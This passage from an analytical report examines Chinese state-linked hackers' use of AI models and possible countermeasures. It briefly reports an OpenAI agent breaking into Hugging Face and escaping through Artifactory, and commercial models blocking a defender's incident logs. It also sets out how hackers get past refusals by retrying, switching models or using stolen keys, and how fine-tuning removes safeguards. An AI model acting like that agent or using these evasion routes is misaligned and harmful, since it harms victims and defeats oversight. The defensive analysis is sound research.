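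That October, OpenAI (2025) reported banning another cluster of accounts, whose users targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks. At least one email address used to register with ChatGPT had reportedly also sent phishing messages. A match like this can link a ChatGPT user to attacks that a security firm has seen from the victim's side. No such match is possible if a group runs DeepSeek's weights on its own server.

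Google also disables accounts, but its experience shows how much a group can get from a model first. According to Google, UNC2814 misrepresented who it was when it asked Gemini to look for flaws in routers. Another Chinese group, UNC795, kept using Gemini after the model refused some of its requests, so it must have found the permitted help useful.

Account closures often come after the damage. Anthropic banned the operators in Changsha only after they had stolen personal data and used Claude to search for unknown flaws in network equipment. One of their automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible flaws in one month. The ban stopped them from using those accounts to look for more, but they could keep any exploits they had already written.

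One of the Changsha operators was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at QiAnXin, a Chinese security company. Such an operator could take experience gained with Claude to an employer that uses a different model. Anthropic shared what it learned from its cases with the authorities and other companies where it thought appropriate, so the ban may have helped defenders even if the operators continued elsewhere.

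### Resellers and stolen keys

A company can ban a hacker only if it can tell which requests are the hacker's. Google described a trade in anonymous access to the better models, including services that create accounts automatically and replace them. Anthropic found that criminals also steal API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use Claude. The hacker's requests then appear to come from the customer, who may have to pay for them.

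In one case, criminals used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A hacker who targeted European political parties ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. Neither case involved Chinese state-linked groups, but they could use the same method.

The way hackers reach a model affects which safeguards can work.

| Type of access | Refusals and filters | Closing the account |
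|---|---|---|
| The hackers' own account | Apply | Cuts the hackers off until they open another |
| A reseller | Apply, if the reseller supplies the real model | Also cuts off the reseller's other customers |
| A key stolen from a customer | Apply | Also interrupts the customer's service |
| Claude Code connected to DeepSeek | Anthropic's do not apply; DeepSeek's may | Anthropic has no use of Claude to block |

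Anthropic described a group of resellers that advertised cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model and stole the customers' passwords. A hacker, or an investigator reading the hacker's files, can therefore wrongly believe that Claude helped with an attack. For example, the Zhuhai operator's settings listed Claude's Opus model, but the requests went through an intermediary, and Unit 42 did not report confirming which model answered them.

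### Delay, cost and detection

Refusals work badly against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a model's safeguards stop nine in ten attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. A hacker who tries 20 times has an 88% chance of getting through at least once. If the company closes the account after three refusals, the chance falls to 27%. With five accounts it rises to 79%, but the hacker must obtain all five and risk discovery each time.

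Monitoring, by contrast, becomes more likely to catch a hacker the more they use the model. If it flags one malicious request in 1,000, it has a 95% chance of detecting an attack that takes 3,000 requests. Agents make many requests, so a provider should find an autonomous attack easier to spot than a few questions about code. But legitimate security testers also set off false alarms, which take time to check.

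The main weakness of detection is that it can be too slow. Anthropic described criminals who went from one stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud account in roughly three hours. A provider that takes a day to review a suspicious account would be too late to stop such an attack, though closing the account would help protect later victims. Closing accounts should be more useful against long espionage operations, where hackers want to stay in a network for months.

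New accounts probably cost a well-funded group little. The delay may matter more, since an agent that loses access to its model halfway through an intrusion can leave the job unfinished. None of the companies has published how long banned hackers took to return, or how many never returned.

### Switching to another model

The hackers can also respond to a refusal by switching to another model. Hunt.io found a framework built for this, called SecFlow, in a separate campaign described in *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026). SecFlow divided an attack among several AI agents. It had five settings for the model behind an agent: one for Claude, one for Qwen and three for DeepSeek. The operator could switch between them without rewriting the tasks.

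With software like this, a refusal from Claude might delay the operator by a few minutes. Hunt.io did not report that any refusal had led the operator to switch, so the software is evidence only that switching was easy. The operator may have wanted the cheapest model for each job, or a backup in case a service went down.

This operator doesn't look much like a Chinese state-linked group. The most extensive break-in was at the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, where the operator took 822 account records and some patients' health information. Other targets would fit such a group, including Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of the Kuomintang, one of Taiwan's main political parties.

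Switching models sets hackers back when the new model is worse at the task. DeepSeek is good enough for collecting internet addresses or adapting a published exploit, so a refusal from Claude does little more than inconvenience them. For the hardest work, they have no equal substitute for the top American models. Even Kimi K3 was far behind those models at writing browser exploits. American safeguards therefore probably do the most good by keeping hackers from using abilities that open-weight models don't yet have.

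Anthropic found no malicious hacking with its most capable models, Fable and Mythos, between December 2025 and August 2026. All the hacking cases it described involved its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. This is encouraging, but it isn't proof that the safeguards held, because Anthropic may have missed some misuse of the stronger models and hackers may have had less access to them. Hackers did want such models. One Russian-speaking group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days while trying to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. The group tried more than a dozen ways to reach the model, and all of them failed.

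That kind of protection lasts only until hackers can download a comparable model, which would take several months by AISI's estimate of the gap.

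## How did Western governments and China respond?

TeamT5's findings drew very little official reaction. No official or legislator in the United States, Europe, Japan or Australia appears to have cited them in public. The US government announced several measures against DeepSeek and Chinese hackers over the next two months, but for other reasons. It had already issued one of them, a ban on DeepSeek in civilian agencies, a month before Bloomberg's article.

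### Who reacted to TeamT5?

Bloomberg's article, as Deccan Chronicle ran it, mentions anxieties among US national security officials, but their worry about AI and hacking does not necessarily mean they accept that attacks doubled.

Two other items are less official than they look. The OECD database entry carries a notice that its contents don't represent the official views of the OECD or its members. The headline of Pérez Izquierdo's article refers to a gap that "worries the West", but the gap is Pérez Izquierdo's own comparison of Western and Chinese safeguards.

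In November, the FBI reported that attackers' copies of Artex mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. This was the clearest official statement about hackers' use of DeepSeek and supports part of what TeamT5 said, but the FBI's warning was about Artex rather than DeepSeek.

American legislators had paid more attention to an earlier case involving an American model. On December 17, 2025, subcommittees of the House Homeland Security Committee heard four witnesses on the Chinese campaign that used Claude, according to Rob T. Lee in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model*. One was Logan Graham of Anthropic. The company had disclosed the campaign a month earlier, so Congress had a detailed account and someone to question about it, while DeepSeek has given foreign legislators neither.

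### What worries officials and analysts

In the autumn, British and American agencies both cited cheap models when they warned about AI-assisted attacks. At DeepSeek's off-peak prices, a contractor could run one long task against each of 1,000 organisations for about $750 in total, so even targets that probably have nothing of value may be worth trying.

Another concern is attribution, which governments usually need before they can bring charges or impose sanctions. If many groups use the same few models and the same agent framework, their attacks look more alike. When the FBI warned on December 5 that hackers were using AI against governments around the world, it did not say who was responsible.

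No single country's rules cover every part of an attack. Suppose a hacker in China uses DeepSeek's hosted service to break into Lantern Pumps in Taiwan. If DeepSeek notices, Chinese rules require it to report the hacker to the Chinese authorities, but it has no obvious duty to warn Taiwan. Taiwan's police can examine Lantern's mail server but can't make DeepSeek hand over its records. The United States can stop its own agencies from buying DeepSeek's products, but that doesn't help Lantern.

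American officials also worry that businesses are coming to rely on Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee found that these models were spreading through the American economy. The officials' concern is mostly about data and supply rather than hacking.

### Kang Lee's argument

Kang Lee used TeamT5's findings to make a broader argument in The Insider, a Russian investigative news outlet, on September 28. Lee works on technology and geopolitics in Asia at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank.

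Lee argues that Chinese models make hackers harder to trace and stop. Hackers choose these models because they are cheap and have weak safeguards, and unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, the companies behind them don't report criminal use. The authorities therefore miss many attacks, and the number keeps growing.

Lee starts from three events in August, including Dream's report on the AI-assisted attack on Taiwan's government in July. According to Lee, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records. But Dream couldn't determine which model the agents used, so the attack is not evidence that Chinese models in particular help hackers hide.

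Another was Bloomberg's article on TeamT5. Lee writes that attacks more than doubled after the groups handed work to "DeepSeek and other open-source models", but TeamT5 had linked the rise to AI in general.

The third had nothing to do with AI. On August 26, two days after Bloomberg's article, the US Justice Department seized the internet domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. QScan searched other people's systems for weaknesses, and QTRouter relayed the hackers' traffic. A contractor group that the FBI calls QTFY built both platforms. QTFY worked for a company in Nanjing whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the People's Liberation Army. The group's targets included NASA and the US Senate, and in September 2024 it broke into Energy Department laboratories and the National Institutes of Health.

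Lee is right that companies' reports make a difference. CFR's *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* notes that Anthropic itself disclosed the 2025 campaign, and OpenAI has reported closing the accounts of Chinese state-linked groups. DeepSeek has published nothing comparable, though any such reports would cover only its hosted service.

Lee's claim that attacks are harder to trace is only partly right. Investigators identified DeepSeek in the Zhuhai case, the South Korean bank attacks and the European telecoms break-in without any reported help from the company. Hunt.io also used ordinary methods to find the campaign that combined Claude Code with DeepSeek. According to Cyber Security News, it started with malware control servers that another security firm had documented in May, and these led it to the hackers' open folder. But the public record only includes hackers who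 left evidence, so a careful group using a private copy of DeepSeek could be missing from it.

The older methods were also slow. The group QTFY operated from May 2018 to June 2026, so it had been active for about eight years when the Justice Department seized its domains. Chinese hackers could avoid punishment without AI, and those who use it still need servers and domains that governments can seize.

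A seizure may now disrupt hackers for less time than it used to. An analyst writing for Lawfare, an American website on law and national security, expects hackers who have learned to speed up their development with AI to return fairly quickly, after which investigators have to find and identify them again. This is a more convincing version of Lee's worry, because investigators can still catch such groups but have to do it more often.

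In August, the US government decided to let companies act against foreign hackers, which also makes attribution more important. Chinese contractors share tools, and hackers often attack from rented or hijacked computers, so a company could misidentify the attackers and act against the wrong people.

Lee also describes how little urgency there was in Taiwan. At meetings there in July, people repeatedly mentioned, without real alarm, the 2.4 million intrusion attempts a day that the National Security Bureau had counted in 2024. Lee cites the 2025 figure of 2.63 million alongside it, but the two can't be used to measure growth because the earlier figure covers government networks and the later one covers critical infrastructure.

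In its introduction to Lee's essay, The Insider says that nobody has taken concrete countermeasures. The US government had acted against DeepSeek and against Chinese hackers by then, but none of its measures made DeepSeek harder for hackers to use.

### The distillation advisory

In a joint advisory on September 8, three American agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of copying abilities from American models through distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). Developers often do this legitimately with their own models, but the agencies alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok against the American companies' terms, "likely with Chinese government awareness".

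The companies allegedly bought subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They also used "transfer stations", resellers that forward requests and hide their origin. Hackers use resellers too, which gives American AI companies a second reason to look for this traffic.

The agencies advised American AI companies to watch for accounts whose use is far out of proportion to their subscriptions and to share their findings with each other. They also suggested subtly altering the answers to suspected distillers to make the copied data less useful. The advice puts no restriction on DeepSeek.

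US officials said distillation could improve China's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Lianhe Zaobao. If they are right, a hacker whom Claude refuses to help can use a model trained partly on Claude's answers. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, the strongest of the Chinese models that the British and American governments had tested for hacking.

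The case is weaker for DeepSeek. The agencies say it copied nine kinds of ability, including legal work, creative writing and "agentic functions", but they don't list hacking. Better agent skills could still help a hacker, but the accusation concerns R1 and V3, not the V4 models that hackers were using by the summer of 2026.

The agencies say DeepSeek copied the listed American models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the list includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released at the end of September 2025. Either the copying continued later than they say or the list is partly wrong.

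China rejected the accusation, which its embassy in Washington called a deliberate attack on the development of China's AI industry. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning also responded, as China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported.

### Bans on DeepSeek in government

The Department of Homeland Security issued the order banning DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies on July 24, before TeamT5's August study, so the ban was not a response to it. The order became public on October 19 (Nagle, 2026, *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems*).

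Agencies must stop buying DeepSeek's products and other companies' products built on its technology, and remove any they already have, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026). National security systems are exempt. An agency could ask for an exception within 60 days if, for example, the ban would interfere with critical work. That period, counted from July 24, ended almost four weeks before the public learned of the order.

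Homeland Security's reasons concern risks to DeepSeek's users. The company's servers are in China, where the authorities have broad powers to access private companies' systems, so an official who typed sensitive material into the app could be passing it to the Chinese government. The department added that the models might contain malware or other weaknesses.

The argument about servers doesn't apply to a downloaded copy that runs on American computers. The order still seems to cover such copies when they are part of another company's product, which may be its most significant effect. The order applies to 102 agencies, according to ChinaTechNews' *Beijing Hits Back After U.S. Orders Federal Agencies to Ban Chinese AI* (2026), but no public record shows that any of them was using DeepSeek in its working systems.

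The 2018 law behind the order lets Homeland Security exclude suppliers from civilian agencies, while the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence decide for their own parts of the government, according to Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025). Homeland Security therefore couldn't have banned DeepSeek across the whole government. Congress had already passed a law in December 2025 that targeted DeepSeek in the intelligence agencies' national security systems.

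A Senate bill would also require executive agencies to remove DeepSeek. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, it covers the app and any successor from High-Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High-Flyer owns. The bill might not cover an American product built on DeepSeek's downloaded weights.

Texas, New York and Virginia had earlier restricted DeepSeek through their governors or agencies, and legislators in Georgia and Kansas had introduced bills, according to LexBlog, which publishes lawyers' commentary. One state's executive order bars employees from using DeepSeek's AI on government devices and everyone from using it over the state's wireless networks.

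The table compares these measures by how they affect a hacker who uses DeepSeek.

| Measure | Date | What it covers | Effect on hackers who use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| State restrictions | From 2025 | State governments' devices and networks | None |
| Federal law | December 2025 | Intelligence agencies' national security systems | None |
| Homeland Security order | July 24, 2026; public in October | Purchases and existing systems in civilian agencies | None |
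| Seizure of QTFY's domains | August 26, 2026 | One contractor group's platforms | Disrupts that group, whatever model it uses |
| Decision to let companies act | August 2026 | Companies' action against foreign hackers | Depends on whether companies can identify them |
| Distillation advisory | September 8, 2026 | Advice to American AI companies | At most, slows the improvement of future models |

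### China's denials and counter-accusations

China does not appear to have answered TeamT5's claims, either when Bloomberg asked for comment or since then.

Asked about QTFY three days after the article, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian denied that China supports hacking. He said that China opposes hacking and combats it under the law, and that the American statement "lacks evidence and confuses right and wrong", according to Feng's *China rejects US cyber smear* (2026) in Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper. CNA's *China rejects US hacking claims* (2026) also presents the remarks as a response to the domain seizures, so they can't be used as China's reply to the findings about DeepSeek.

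A court had authorised the seizures, so the Justice Department must have shown a judge some evidence. The standard of proof for a seizure is much lower than for a conviction, but the department still presented more evidence than Lin did.

Lin then accused the United States of being the world's largest "hacking empire". Lin's main example was an alleged NSA attack on China's National Time Service Center, which keeps the country's standard time. China's Ministry of State Security said in October 2025 that it had solid evidence of the attack, and Lin complained that Washington had never responded. Even if the accusation is true, it has no bearing on whether QTFY broke into American laboratories, since both governments can be spying on each other.

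Lin ended more mildly, saying the two countries should take the lead in following international rules in cyberspace (Global Times, *US statement lacks factual evidence and turns facts on their head*, 2026).

China's government also worries about foreign AI. In September, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, described Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking ability. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, notes that Chen did not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Chen's ministry is among the agencies American prosecutors link to Chinese hacking contractors, so the warning is not neutral. But the fear is reasonable, since American models are the strongest at this kind of work. Chen listed six AI risks and put threats to China's political system, such as rumours produced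 cheaply with AI, ahead of hacking.

Beijing responded more forcefully to the DeepSeek ban. Mao Ning said China opposed "overstretching the concept of national security" and would protect its companies, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. ban on DeepSeek AI tools* (2026). The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and threatened "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively harmed China's interests, according to Global Times' *China slams US' ban of DeepSeek from government systems* (2026). DeepSeek did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026).

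The United States and China were still talking about AI. The United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of incidents that affect national security. In mid-October, China proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models. If the restrictions covered downloadable weights, they might keep future models from foreign hackers, but Chinese state-linked groups could presumably still get them in China.

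### China's inquiry into DeepSeek and Moonshot

China's government has also reportedly investigated DeepSeek, though not over hacking. After Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and other companies of secretly passing questions from their chatbots' users to Claude, the Cyberspace Administration of China reportedly sent officials to question executives and staff at DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices. Lianhe Zaobao reported the visits on September 23, repeating a Bloomberg summary of a report in the American technology publication The Information, which relied on unnamed sources.

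The officials wanted to know how much data had leaked. According to the report, Beijing feared that sensitive information from China's military, police and companies had reached an American firm. Homeland Security's case against DeepSeek rests on much the same fear, that sensitive American information could reach a Chinese firm.

Nothing in the report suggests that the officials asked about hackers using DeepSeek. But if Anthropic's accusation is true, Claude answered some of the questions people thought they were asking DeepSeek, and Anthropic may have records of them, which could matter for the hacking cases too.

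## What could reduce the misuse of open models?

According to NDTV, among the groups that TeamT5 named, Grimfengxi used DeepSeek to create exploit code, Huapi probably used it to attack a company's email system, and Teleboyi used it to collect internet addresses. Most proposals for controlling open models would not have made any of these jobs harder or riskier. The measures most likely to help are ordinary security steps that the targets can take themselves.

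### Monitoring by the companies that host models

Bloomberg did not report how any of the three groups accessed the model. If they used DeepSeek's hosted service, DeepSeek could have closed their accounts. That would probably have hindered Grimfengxi most, because requests for exploit code stand out more than requests for a list of addresses.

If DeepSeek alone closed hackers' accounts, they could move to another host, because any company can download the weights and sell access. Microsoft, for example, offers R1 to its cloud customers, according to People's Daily Online's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). A big American cloud firm would be a risky choice for a state-linked group, because it has payment records and must obey American courts. But the group needs only one host that doesn't look closely at its customers. Hosts could check customers' identities,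 as banks do, though a contractor like i-Soon might well pass because it is a real company.

If every hosting company turned a group away, the group could still run its own copy of the model. The cost would matter to a small contractor but hardly to a government agency.

### Testing before release

Under its December policy, DeepSeek must test models intended for open release without the filters it uses on its own service. Hackers can also retrain a downloaded model, so a realistic test has to include retraining. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also says that a worst-case assessment requires retraining. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote that they knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported a test with retraining before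 release.

Testing hinders hackers only if the developer then changes the model or doesn't release it. V4 might well have passed the tests, because it was months behind the best closed models. A limit strict enough to keep Teleboyi from getting its list of addresses would rule out almost every open model that can write code.

A developer can also offer a model on its own service first and publish the weights later. Casper and colleagues describe this as a way to notice unexpected misuse while the developer can still act on it. Moonshot waited 11 days before publishing Kimi K3's weights, too short a time to learn much about how hackers use a model. A delay of several months would give defenders more time to prepare, but hackers would still get their private copies eventually.

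### Can training make a model worse at hacking?

Researchers have tried to build limits into a model's weights, so that the limits remain after someone downloads the model. They judge these methods by how much fine-tuning (further training on chosen text) it takes to remove the limits.

Limits that developers add to a finished model don't last. Casper and colleagues report that fine-tuning has consistently undone the leading methods within dozens of steps, each a small adjustment to the model's weights. The most durable methods withstood several hundred steps when outside researchers attacked them, although the inventors of such methods often reported thousands.

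Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better than adding safeguards afterwards. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that it made models more than ten times as resistant to retraining as the best of those later methods did. Undoing it took up to 10,000 training steps and 305 million tokens of text, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026).

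Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, added a further step, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. They removed the most medical 20% of the training text. Then, after every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting some of the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text each model needed to catch up with one trained on all the text. The table gives the results for their largest model, with about a billion parameters.

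| Method | Medical text needed to undo it | Compared with filtering documents |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out whole documents | 0.10 million tokens | 1 |
| Filtering documents, then "unlearning" after training | 0.15 million tokens | 1.5 times |
| Filtering out individual tokens | 0.23 million tokens | 2.2 times |
| Filtering documents and suppressing the subject during training | 2.09 million tokens | 20 times |

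(These totals aren't comparable with the 305 million tokens above, because the researchers used different models, subjects and thresholds.)

The new method was only three times as durable as filtering in their smallest model, so it may work even better in models as large as DeepSeek's. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the text the model had learned from. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Retraining V4-Pro would cost more because it is larger, but a state agency could afford it.

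*Deep Ignorance* suggests that the real obstacle may be finding good text for the fine-tuning, which could cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. This obstacle is more plausible for biological weapons than for hacking, because exploit code is easy to find on GitHub and an established group also has years of its own work to train on.

Hacking skills are also harder to separate from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues leave open whether filtering can limit skills that attackers and defenders share. *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026) tries to separate hands-on attack methods from conceptual and defensive discussion, and marks the attack methods instead of deleting them. But its keywords for attack methods include basic processor instructions and the names of common security-testing tools, which defenders also write about.

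A model can also use information it never learned in training. Casper and colleagues describe a model with little knowledge of biological threats that could still answer questions about them when given a relevant textbook or paper. The agent in Zhuhai downloaded its exploits, and Earth Krahang started from published code. Grimfengxi could have done the same, and Teleboyi's task needed very little specialist knowledge.

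### Why Hugging Face used a Chinese model

A model that knew less about hacking would also be less useful to defenders. In July 2026, for example, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's agent.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the security team first sent the attack logs to leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and exploit code. So the team ran GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers. The disclosure calls privacy "a second benefit", since the logs and the stolen credentials they mentioned never left the company. Hugging Face did not name the models it tried first, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable.

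The team used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, which it estimated would usually have taken days. The team also deciphered most of the encrypted code that the agent had used, according to a later timeline quoted in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*.

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, cited the case as a reason to loosen the limits on American models, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*. But Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that attackers' agents ignore guardrails and that open models are the fastest way to give defenders the same abilities. Delangue's business depends on open models, but the underlying complaint is fair, because a security team can't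 wait for a provider to approve its requests during an attack.

Special access for defenders would solve part of this problem. After the breach, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for approved security teams (OpenAI, 2026). But a company would need to join such a programme before an attack, and would still have to send its logs to an outsider. Hugging Face advises defenders to choose a model they can run themselves, and to check it, before they need it.

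The case is a good argument for open weights but not for weak refusals. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests in CAISI's tests, and Hugging Face still found it useful. DeepSeek could probably make its models refuse more of those requests without hindering investigators. The case doesn't show whether open weights help defenders more than attackers, because the attacker was a set of OpenAI's models running with reduced safeguards.

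### Licences and national bans

A licence that forbids hacking would not have stopped the three groups, since hackers who break into companies already ignore the law. It could have more influence on companies that resell a model, because they have contracts and reputations to lose. DeepSeek could, for example, require resellers to watch for misuse.

Bans on DeepSeek in Western offices don't restrict hackers in China because the bans cover only the offices' own computers. If Teleboyi wanted to map an American agency's domains, it could run the model on its own server or use DeepSeek's service in China. The agency would receive only network traffic, so removing DeepSeek from its computers wouldn't prevent this.

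South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The restriction did not stop a hacker from using DeepSeek's models to attack South Korean banks in autumn 2026. Extending it to the banks would not have helped, because the hacker was not using the banks' copy of DeepSeek.

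The American order doesn't cover private companies or individuals. Even if the United States banned DeepSeek completely, DeepSeek would still have its customers in China, and nobody can recall the weights it has already released.

### An agreement between the United States and China

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). In November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Such an exchange could reduce misuse if it persuaded Chinese developers to test how their models behave after retraining.

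The incident channel is unlikely to hinder state-linked groups. Bessent described it as a way for each side to warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, but the governments have not said who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel suits accidents like the Hugging Face breach. It could help against espionage only if China warned the United States about hackers working for China's own agencies.

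Other agreements have been just as vague. In July, 21 Asia-Pacific economies, including the US and China, endorsed open-source models with "strong security assurance" (*US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC*, The News International, 2026). At their November meeting in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI, but neither side explained how this would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen, 2026).

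Cooperation against criminals and independent hackers is more realistic, because some of them, like the Zhuhai operator, also look for targets in China. Both governments would benefit if DeepSeek closed those users' accounts, though the groups TeamT5 named would probably keep theirs.

### What defenders can do

Defenders can protect their systems without knowing which model the hackers use, and Britain's cyber security centre expects good security practice to stop nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. Such measures might have stopped Huapi's attack on an email system, though Bloomberg didn't report which weakness the group tried to exploit. A company can't prevent Teleboyi from listing its public addresses, but it can shorten the list by disconnecting unneeded machines from the internet.

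Login requirements have the clearest record of stopping attacks in these cases. They stopped the Zhuhai agent's attack on n8n, according to Unit 42, and Storm-0940's password guessing in October also failed. This evidence comes from real attacks, but without a comparison group. Login requirements help less once an attacker has stolen valid credentials, as Storm-0940 did at ConnectWise and OpenAI's agent did at Hugging Face.

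There are also strong reasons to patch faster. Installing the available fixes would have closed the routes that the DeepSeek agent used in the European telecoms case, but the investigators couldn't measure how often the agent would have found another. Hugging Face wrote in a timeline quoted by Willison (2026) that AI agents can test more routes and replace failed ones faster, so ordinary weaknesses become "more expensive for defenders".

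Quick detection matters for the same reason. Hugging Face's AI-assisted monitoring flagged the July intrusion, but the agent had moved through several groups of internal servers over a weekend. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes on any day. It has not published a test of how much damage this would prevent.

Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before hackers do. After the breach, OpenAI's models found further flaws in Artifactory, the program its agent had escaped through. Willison counted eight flaws credited to OpenAI staff in the notes for the corrected version, though this count doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented. Publishing a fix can also help hackers work out what was wrong, as it did in Google's November case, so finding flaws faster helps most when organisations also install the fixes faster.

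A pilot project in Texas could provide better evidence. The Center for AI Safety describes Project Watershed 250 as a six-month effort to find and address security weaknesses at water facilities there. If officials compared later break-ins at these facilities with those at similar ones in other states, they could estimate how many attacks the project prevents.
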